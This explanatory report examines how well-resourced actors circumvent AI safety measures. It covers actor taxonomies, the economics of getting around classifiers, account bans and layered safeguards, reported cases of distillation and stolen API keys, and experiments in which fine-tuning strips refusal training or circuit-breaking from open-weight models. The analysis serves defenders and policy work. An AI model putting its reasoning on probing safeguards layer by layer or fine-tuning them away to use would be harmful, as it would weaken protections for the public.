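# Circumvention of AI safety measures by well-resourced actors

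## Who the actors are and what the safety measures do

AI developers and the governments that oversee them take steps to stop people from using AI models for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. They remove dangerous texts from training data, train models to refuse certain requests, check who their customers are, and limit who can buy the chips that models run on. Here, "safety measure" means any such step. How well a measure works depends a great deal on who is trying to get around it.

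When a chatbot refuses to help a lone user with a dangerous pathogen, the user can reword the question or try another chatbot, but has few other options. A large AI company has many more. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a campaign to harvest Claude's answers as training material. Anthropic attributes the campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and counted more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. Alibaba also trains its own models, the Qwen family, so a project there could continue even if Claude refused to help.

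A well-resourced actor is a person or organisation, such as Alibaba, with much more money, data, computing power or expertise than an ordinary user. The term applies regardless of intent.

### Money, data and expertise

Money, data and expertise each help an actor get around different safety measures. Money buys accounts, staff, time and computing power, so an actor with money can repeat an attempt thousands of times or train a model from scratch. Data means texts, biological sequences or recorded conversations that an actor can use to train a model, including material the original developer deliberately left out. Expertise lets an actor split a dangerous project into questions that look like ordinary science and judge whether the answers are correct. Anthropic's investigators treat openly stated malice as a sign that a user is probably not very sophisticated.

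Criminal groups have hacking skills and some money, and they steal much of what else they need. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, who stole a victim's API key (a credential that lets software use a model and charges the key's owner) and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Rival AI companies have chips, engineers who know how to train models, and many conversations with their own users. They can also buy data. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, paid outside vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

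Scientists at state research institutes know the subject, have unpublished results and in some cases work with live viruses in high-containment laboratories. They seem to lack a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), or at least permission to use an American one. Several of the scientists Anthropic traced had reached its models through proxy resellers, which sell access through accounts that hide the real user.

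Intelligence services have more of nearly every resource than other actors, though public figures on them are rough. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cites a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and alleged North Korean spending of between $400 million and $800 million.

Many of these actors have not been shown to want to hurt anyone. A company that copies a competitor's model wants a better product. Anthropic describes the biologists in its case studies as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. Their research is dual use: the same knowledge could serve a vaccine or a weapon, and even the researchers may not know which. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic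 or defensive work. A safety measure that relies on detecting bad intentions will therefore miss some of the most important actors.

Developers' safety policies often describe potential attackers only vaguely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) extracted every description of an attacker from the published safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, a small AI company, was unusually exact, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and three described no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. Zhang also found that major developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had mostly published nothing on the subject.

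His own proposal is to rate an actor on six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This is more precise than rating only money, data and expertise, and probably better for designing a test. But most of the existing evidence doesn't describe actors in that much detail, and the scale already in common use is simpler.

### RAND's scale of operational capacity

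That scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report on how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. RAND sorted attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Other assets | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
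| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or inside access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover from a state | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
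| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each budget is for a single operation, not the whole organisation. An intelligence agency can easily run an OC2 operation, and RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The categories are points on a continuum, and each includes all the capabilities of those below it. RAND also warns that the dollar figures can mislead for states. A state reuses the tools it has already built, so one more attack costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer.

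Other researchers have adopted the scale. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reused the definitions word for word for a different problem, the theft of research know-how. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) places an amateur fraudster at OC1 and a small ransomware gang at about OC3. RAND pairs each category with a security level meant to withstand it, and some developers cite those levels in their safety policies. A system at the second level "can likely thwart" most OC2 efforts, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rightly points out that nobody has put a probability on "likely".

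A bigger limitation for this subject is that RAND built the scale for break-ins, so it mostly grades the expertise of hackers and spies. A senior virologist at a state institute, working alone with no security training, would rank at OC1 or below, yet biological safeguards have to account for people like her. Google DeepMind similarly separates the ability to steal a model from the uplift it would provide, meaning how much more an actor can do with the model than with other available means. In its safety policy, which Zhang quotes, the company says that the actors who would gain the most uplift for chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be capable of stealing the weights at the level of an OC3 group.

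AI may also be blurring the categories. Anthropic reports that an activist hacker with stolen API keys, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is one company's interpretation of its own cases, and it selected notable ones. If it is right, RAND's headcounts are already too high for some operations.

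### The measures, in the order in which they act

The earliest measure is pretraining data filtering. The developer removes texts or biological sequences on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judge in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as using offensive language. They add that nobody can be sure of catching every harmful text in such a large dataset, and that some knowledge, such as how to write good code, is too useful to remove even though it can also help to attack computers.

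Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests. Human raters score the model's answers, and the developer trains it to give the kinds of answers that score well, including refusals. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, and a user who finds the right wording may still be able to extract it, which is called a jailbreak.

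Once the model is in service, the provider can add safety classifiers, which are separate models that scan requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Developers tune them to particular dangers and often deliberately allow content outside those areas. Anthropic's biological classifier, for example, is meant to keep novices away from known, potentially catastrophic weapons, and it let through most of the work on novel toxins that the company later found troubling.

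Account and regional restrictions determine who may send requests. Anthropic does not offer service in China, Russia or Iran. If it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. Restricted release is stricter and limits a model, or some of its abilities, to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models in this way, and its investigators now think trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

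All the safety measures that run on the provider's servers depend on the weights staying there. Protecting the weights takes ordinary security measures, such as locked-down networks, vetted staff and guarded buildings, applied much more strictly than usual. The effort is warranted because a thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) to run a model once someone has it.

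The last measure applies to hardware. Governments, especially the US government, restrict exports of advanced AI chips to certain countries. These restrictions limit how large a model an actor can train and how many copies of a model it can run, including models it downloaded or stole.

Developers combine these measures in the hope that one will catch what another misses, a strategy called defence in depth. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as multiple layers of independent safeguards. Classifiers, account checks and restricted release are not fully independent, because they all sit between the user and the weights, and somebody who obtains the weights gets past all of them at once.

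### Open-weight and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's service. There are intermediate arrangements, but the main distinction is whether the weights are public, because the provider loses control of the model once they are. The provider of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, block requests, close accounts, fix a weakness overnight or withdraw the model altogether, but nobody can do these things to a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer.

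A developer can publish a safety classifier alongside an open-weight model, which is useful to honest businesses that build on the model. But a user who doesn't want the classifier can simply not run it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such tools trivial to disable. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can weaken or remove it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. They have already produced thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. The remaining measures described above are data filtering, which acts before release, and chip controls, which act on the hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint agenda for safety research, accordingly emphasizes what a developer can do before release, such as deliberately retraining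 a model for harm to see how bad the result is, and society's ability to withstand misuse afterwards.

Open weights have advantages, including independent research and access for people who cannot pay a provider. None of this settles whether developers should publish them, but publication is irreversible. The stakes also rise as the models improve, and in late 2025 Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

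Providers also have less control over hosted models than it may seem. They see which account sent a request but not who wrote it, and a proxy reseller can put dozens of customers behind one account. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, and one platform that Anthropic investigated used such a service to hide what its users were asking. A competitor can also train its own model on enough of a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of the original's abilities but, according to Anthropic, none of its safeguards.

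### Four meanings of "effective"

People who argue over whether a safety measure works often mean different things by "works". A measure may *prevent* an actor from doing something. It may *increase the resources needed*, so that the actor still succeeds but spends more money, time or skilled labour. It may *delay* the actor while defenders prepare. Or it may *detect* the attempt, which someone else must then stop.

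A safeguard that blocks most attempts can still fail against an actor with the money to keep trying. Bengio and colleagues report tests in which attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of success would be about 7 percent, and an attacker with a hundred attempts would get through 99.9 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the exact figure is not reliable. Still, a safeguard that stops 93 requests in 100 comes close to preventing misuse by a casual user, while it adds only a modest expense for a company with thousands of accounts.

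Safety measures can delay an actor very briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that resold its models to virologists, and the operator was back within days. The ban failed as prevention, but the investigation was valuable for detection, because Anthropic learned who was using the platform and for what, and shared this with other laboratories and governments. Some measures are meant only for detection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses watermarks, hidden marks that link a text or image to the model that produced it. Watermarks cannot stop misuse, but they make it harder for the people responsible to stay anonymous afterwards.

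Different kinds of evidence bear on prevention, cost, delay and detection. Experiments on open-weight models come closest to testing prevention, but they can only show that a safeguard survived a stated amount of retraining. Cost models and red-team tests, in which hired experts attack a system with its owner's consent, measure the money or hours an attack takes. Estimates of smuggled chips bear mostly on delay. Case reports and court records cover only what somebody detected, so they cannot show how much went unnoticed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

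## How an actor's resources change what a measure costs to get around

Someone who wants a model's help with a forbidden project rarely depends on one model. They can try to break a hosted model's safeguards, adapt an open-weight model, steal a company's weights, train their own model, or hire people who already have the expertise. A safety measure usually makes one of these routes more expensive. It stops an actor only if the cheapest remaining route to the same capability costs more than they can afford or think the capability is worth.

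### The cheapest route

Every route has a fixed cost, which the actor pays once, and a cost per use. For an open-weight model, the fixed cost covers the staff, data and computing time it takes to adapt the model, and the cost per use is mostly hardware and electricity. If a route has fixed cost F and cost per use c, and the actor needs n uses, the whole route costs F + cn. The barrier in front of the actor is the smallest of these totals:

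barrier = minimum, over all routes, of (F + cn)

Suppose it costs $60 to break a hosted model's safeguard and $2,000 to adapt an open-weight substitute, ignoring the cost per use for now. These numbers are invented, though red-team tests provide real ones for hosted models. The table shows what happens when the developer strengthens the hosted model's safeguard, and then when data filtering also makes the substitute harder to adapt.

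| Situation | Breaking the hosted safeguard | Adapting the open-weight substitute | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $60 | $2,000 | $60 |
| Stronger hosted safeguard | $100,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Stronger hosted safeguard and data filtering | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The stronger safeguard costs over 1,600 times as much to break, but the barrier rises only to $2,000 because the actor switches to the open-weight substitute. Raising the cost of breaking the hosted safeguard above $2,000 therefore makes no difference to this actor. Filtering then raises the barrier to $100,000, which makes the hosted safeguard worth strengthening again. An actor with $5,000 could easily have paid for the open-weight route before filtering but can now afford neither route. An actor with $5 million can still get through by spending 2 percent of its budget.

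An actor can use whichever developer's model is easiest to misuse, so one company's filtering achieves little if another company publishes an equally capable model without it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe a recent case in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They judge that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities, without meaningful safeguards against misuse, though they work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

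The cost per use matters to actors who work at scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared the two kinds of model in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long simulated attack on a company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.5, and an estimated $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far. Add these to the invented fixed costs at the start of the example. The hosted model costs $60 plus $85 a run and the open-weight model $2,000 plus $46 a run. Up to 49 runs, it is cheaper to break the hosted safeguard. From the fiftieth run on, the open-weight model is cheaper, even though the safeguard costs next to nothing to break. Heavy users therefore have a reason to leave the provider's service, and its monitoring, that has nothing to do with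 how good the safeguard is. (AISI used advertised prices and says that real costs may vary.)

An actor's ability to use the largest open-weight models depends on the hardware it can get. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a September 2026 survey by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower than the leader on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points lower. A hobbyist can download the largest models but would have to rent the hardware to run them, perhaps from a company that monitors its customers. A state laboratory or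 a large technology firm may already own enough chips.

An actor can also get around a safeguard by doing without AI. A state that employs virologists can ask them instead, so a model's uplift, measured in money, is at most what the state pays them. An actor with the money to break any safeguard may therefore have the least reason to try, at least for questions its own experts can answer. The limit is higher where a model can do something the experts can't, or can do in a day what would take them a year.

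### Which resource each measure makes scarce

So far this report has given each route a single price, but the price depends on what the actor already owns. Each safety measure makes a particular resource scarce, and is most expensive to get around for actors who lack that resource.

To restore knowledge that pretraining data filtering removed, an actor has to collect the right texts or sequences and train the model on them. Collecting the data may well be harder than the training, but a virology institute with years of unpublished results has already done much of that work. If those results cut the cost of adapting the filtered substitute from $200,000 to $10,000, the barrier in the example is $10,000 for the institute and still $100,000 for a company with no such data.

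Getting around a safety classifier mainly takes expertise and time. Someone has to find out by trial and error what gets through, and judge the model's answers. A rich actor can hire people to do this, but only if suitable people exist and will take the job. The provider can also fix the weakness once it notices it, and then part of the work has to be redone.

Getting around account bans takes money and identities, because a banned user needs a new account, a new means of payment and sometimes a new identity document. In the formula, a ban adds to the cost per use, because the actor pays part of the fixed cost again after each ban. This is a burden for one person with one credit card, but the Alibaba-affiliated campaign could treat replacement accounts as a running expense.

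Stealing protected weights requires intrusion skill, which is harder to buy than accounts. Much of what distinguishes RAND's top categories of attacker takes years to acquire, whatever the budget. Chip controls limit access to computing power, so they matter little to an actor that needs only a few answers.

An actor will therefore tend to choose the route that needs the resources they already have. A criminal group might steal someone's access to a hosted model, a rival laboratory might adapt or train a model, and a biologist might supply the missing data. If two measures make the same resource scarce, neither affects actors who already have it. Filtering combined with good weight security is harder to get around, since few organisations have both the missing data and the ability to steal weights, but the combination works only if no route gets past it with just one of the two.

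### Whether layers multiply

The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that their effects multiply. Suppose a request to a hosted model has to pass three layers of safeguards, and each layer lets through one attempt in 100. If the layers are independent, one attempt in 1,000,000 (100 × 100 × 100) gets past all three, so an actor needs a million attempts on average. At a hypothetical price of ten cents an attempt, that comes to $100,000.

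This sum assumes that the actor sees only the overall result. An actor who can work on each layer separately needs about 100 attempts to get past each of the three layers, or about 300 in total, which would cost $30. Similarly, a safe with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, it can be opened by trying at most 300 positions. A fourth layer would add only about 100 attempts for an actor who can take the layers in turn, whereas it would multiply the work by 100 for one who sees only the overall result.

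Getting around a real system probably takes between 300 and 1,000,000 attempts, depending partly on the actor's resources. Money pays for attempts. Expertise reduces the number needed, because a skilled person can often infer from small signs which layer blocked an attempt. A copy of a layer helps even more, because the actor can study it in private for as long as they like without risking an account.

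For defenders, keeping the intermediate results secret matters about as much as the number of layers. A provider can return the same refusal whichever layer blocked a request, limit how many attempts an account gets, and investigate long runs of near misses. But a uniform refusal also inconveniences honest users. A biologist with a legitimate question, for example, isn't told what was wrong with it or how to ask it acceptably.

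Even the figure of 1,000,000 assumes, generously, that the layers fail independently. A developer often builds its layers from similar data and around one definition of danger, so a request that gets past one layer is more likely than average to get past the next. Suppose one request in 100 passes the first layer, half of those pass the second, and half of those pass the third. One request in 400 then gets through, so even an actor who sees only the overall result needs only 400 attempts on average. If every request that passes the first layer also passes the other two, those two add no protection.

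Layered safeguards also multiply the cost of circumvention only on the route they protect. Adding a fourth or fifth classifier to a hosted model doesn't change the cost of adapting an open-weight one, so once the open-weight route is cheaper, further classifiers don't raise the minimum an actor has to spend.

### How long a barrier lasts

Prices also fall over time, whatever a developer does to its own safeguards. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with the formula p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Over time, better chips provide more operations per dollar and better algorithms produce more performance per operation, so the same performance requires less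 investment.

The improvement has two consequences. Under what Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*, a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. Under the *performance effect*, a given investment yields a better model over time, so the actors who were ahead move further forward. In their example, a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some "Capability X". The large developer gets there first, then the company, then the individual, by which time the large developer has a considerably stronger model.

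The access effect can be fast. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image classification halved every nine months. Together these rates would halve the cost about every six and a half months, which is close to the fall in the ImageNet prices. If they applied equally to large language models, which is a big assumption, the actor with $5 million could afford to train a model that had cost $100 million a little over two years earlier. The actor would also need engineers who can manage such a training run.

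In practice, most actors can get a model before they can afford to train one. Pilz and colleagues drop their initial assumption that everyone trains their own model, because a developer that publishes its weights gives others the full result of its investment at once. These models are also getting cheaper to use. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models from a year earlier or less. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that the price of running a model comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens in three years.

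A safeguard on a hosted model can delay an actor only until an open-weight model can do what the hosted model does. If the safeguard would hold out against some actor for three years, but a suitable open-weight model appears after five months, the delay is five months. An actor who is content with the abilities of last year's models may face no delay.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the leading models by an average of four months since the start of the year. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than the best open-weight model now available, as measured by Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model's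 central estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But Mozilla separately calculated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

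AISI's tests of hacking ability are more useful here than general indices, which provide little information about a particular danger. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, on longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 it measured through most of 2025. It considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. AISI warns against drawing inferences about other abilities, so the lag in hacking can't be used to estimate the lag in biology.

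Later results make it harder to say that the gap between open-weight and hosted models is closing steadily. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with the hosted frontier of six to seven months earlier. The gap may have grown because two hosted models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has observed. The evidence suggests that safeguards on a new hosted model can currently provide four months to a little over half a year of protection in cyber operations, and that the figure changes with each major release.

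### Whether defenders use the time

Strong safeguards on hosted models may be worthwhile even if getting around them soon costs no more than an open-weight substitute, because a delay of a few months may be very valuable to people who use it. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can act before others obtain similar abilities without the safeguards. Pilz and colleagues refer to a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors, and argue that any protective measures society takes depend on the length of that period.

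There is some evidence that defenders use the window before others have comparable models. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes a spike in published vulnerabilities after the model appeared. The window was short. Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, but Fasano and colleagues were already describing GLM-5.3 as comparable after five months. That description may be somewhat premature, since counting back from GLM-5.3's August release by Barry's estimate gives a date before Mythos Preview.

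But time helps only if someone uses it, and finding a vulnerability protects nobody until the fix reaches the computers at risk. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could cheaply exploit flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Governments can lose time too. In June 2026, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations, just as intelligence partners warned that the threat was months away.

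Observers disagree about whether attackers or defenders can move faster. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders. A browser company can send one fix to every user within days or weeks, while a hospital may have old equipment, few security staff and no convenient time to shut anything down.

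A delay of a few months helps less in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that a superior model always helps the defender, since even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They suggest controlling physical inputs instead, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, which would still work after the knowledge has spread. Such controls take time to set up, so a delay is useful mainly if governments have begun that work before they need the delay.

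How much the delay helps defenders also depends on who the attacker is. Pilz and colleagues point out that defenders with the best models have their widest lead over individuals, and a much narrower one over authoritarian states or irresponsible companies that can train near-frontier models themselves. These states and companies don't need to wait for published weights, so the open-weight lag may overstate how long defenders have to prepare.

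## Experiments on open-weight models: data filtering and fine-tuning

Open-weight models soon match hosted ones, so developers would like safeguards that are built into the weights and still work after a user fine-tunes the model. Researchers could usually undo early safeguards, such as refusal training or training to suppress what a model had learned about a subject, within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters.) The knowledge was probably still in the model, so a little more training brought it back.

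Pretraining data filtering might last longer, because a model that never learned a subject has no knowledge of it to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on language models more thoroughly than any earlier public work. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes language models. They trained several models from scratch on the same data, changing only the filtering, so any large difference between the models should come from the filter. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which was small even for 2025.

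### What the filter removed

The filter works in two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that are fairly specific to risky areas of biology. The researchers had a language model extract these terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had classed as relevant to biological weapons. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data, and about nine documents in ten pass this way. The second stage uses a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove.

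In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word list alone flagged 98 percent of the documents it should have caught, but more than half of the documents it flagged were false positives. O'Brien and colleagues still used it alone for their strong filter, which deleted every flagged document. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. Their weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier classified as harmless, so it removed only 4.96 percent.

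Running both filtering stages over all the data, including building the classifier, added 0.83 percent to the computing operations needed for training. Filtering took a larger share of chip time. It occupied 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. Much of the filtering is plain text matching, which probably left the chips idle. A developer needs to filter a dataset only once, however many models it trains on that dataset.

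### A test that needed cleaning

The team used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, to measure what the models had learned. The questions cover harmless knowledge close to what somebody making a weapon would need, so the team could use them as a proxy without handling dangerous information.

Some of the test's questions can be answered correctly without knowing any biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent, but always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent. Three language models that saw only the options, not the questions, all answered the same 405 items correctly. A model trained on filtered data could use the same shortcuts and appear to know biology that it had never read. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868. They also made a completion version, in which the model sees each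 option separately and the researchers check which one it rates as the most likely continuation of the question.

| Training data | Cleaned multiple choice | Completion version | General knowledge (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the completion version, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, the filters removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The remaining lead could come from knowledge the filter missed or from shortcuts left in the questions after cleaning. Weaker test-taking skills are unlikely to explain the filtered models' lower scores, because when the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice with multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points and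 the gap between them remained.

General knowledge hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test and is probably a matter of chance.

In a similar, earlier experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the model kept its useful abilities. The two experiments used different tests, so their figures are not directly comparable, but in both, a fair amount of measured ability remained on at least one test.

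### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit-breaking, one of the strongest safeguards that developers can add after training. Circuit-breaking trains a model so that text on a forbidden subject disrupts its internal calculations and keeps it from producing a useful answer. The two approaches did about equally well on unaltered models, with circuit-breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the completion version.

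The difference appeared when the researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning each model on up to 305 million tokens of scientific papers of the kind the filter had removed, over as many as 10,000 steps. Earlier studies of this sort had mostly stopped between 8 and 3,000 steps. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* reports that the model with circuit-breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved, but they were still noticeably behind after the full fine-tuning.

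The test ended at 10,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how many more steps would have closed the gap. O'Brien and colleagues also say that a cleverer attack might do better than theirs, so the result is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with these materials.

Circuit-breaking failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles that contained no dangerous biology. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could disable the safeguard by accident. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. Filtering therefore prevents an actor with no relevant data from using this nearly effortless attack.

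One attack, which alters a model's internal values while the model runs, worked better against the filtered models. It raised their multiple-choice scores but not their completion scores, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the models' use of shortcuts rather than recovering hidden biology knowledge. Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

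### Why data is the bottleneck

UK AISI concluded from the experiment that filtering can be over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. The attack still cost little. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which comes to $170 at $5 a chip-hour. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take the 17 hours to cover all four of the experiment's fine-tuning runs, so they put a single run at close to 10 chip-hours, or $50. By the same arithmetic, the few hundred steps that defeat older safeguards cost a few dollars. A rise from a few dollars to $50 or $170 would deter almost nobody who knows how to fine-tune a model.

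O'Brien and colleagues also argue that someone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands, and that the extra steps cost very little. They expect data to be the scarce resource. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though the material is harmless. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that a good fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time, and they think truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble.

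If they are right, the data costs about a hundred times as much as the computing, or more. But the estimate is rough. The WMDP figure covers subjects other than biology, and it includes writing the exam questions, which an attacker would not need. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so much of the expense lay in choosing them. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that nobody understands how the effort put into a dataset affects how well the fine-tuning works. Their own attack used nearly ideal material, from the collection that the question writers had drawn on. The most useful missing figure is how much an actor could recover with a hastily gathered set of papers, which might be much less or nearly as much.

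EleutherAI distinguishes tamper resistance from what it calls tamper robustness, the ability to withstand fine-tuning on any amount of good data. It does not expect filtering to achieve robustness, but hopes that resistance is enough to stop "data-scarce actors". Further training did raise the filtered models' scores, so the experiment does not fully support Casper's stronger claim, in a University of Oxford press release (2025), that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts."

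Lone enthusiasts and most criminal groups are short of data in this sense, but a virology institute is not. A technology company with no biologists falls in between, because it can pay for what it lacks. Tens of thousands of dollars is more than the whole budget of an OC2 operation on RAND's scale, but a small part of the $1 million available at OC3.

### What filtering cannot remove

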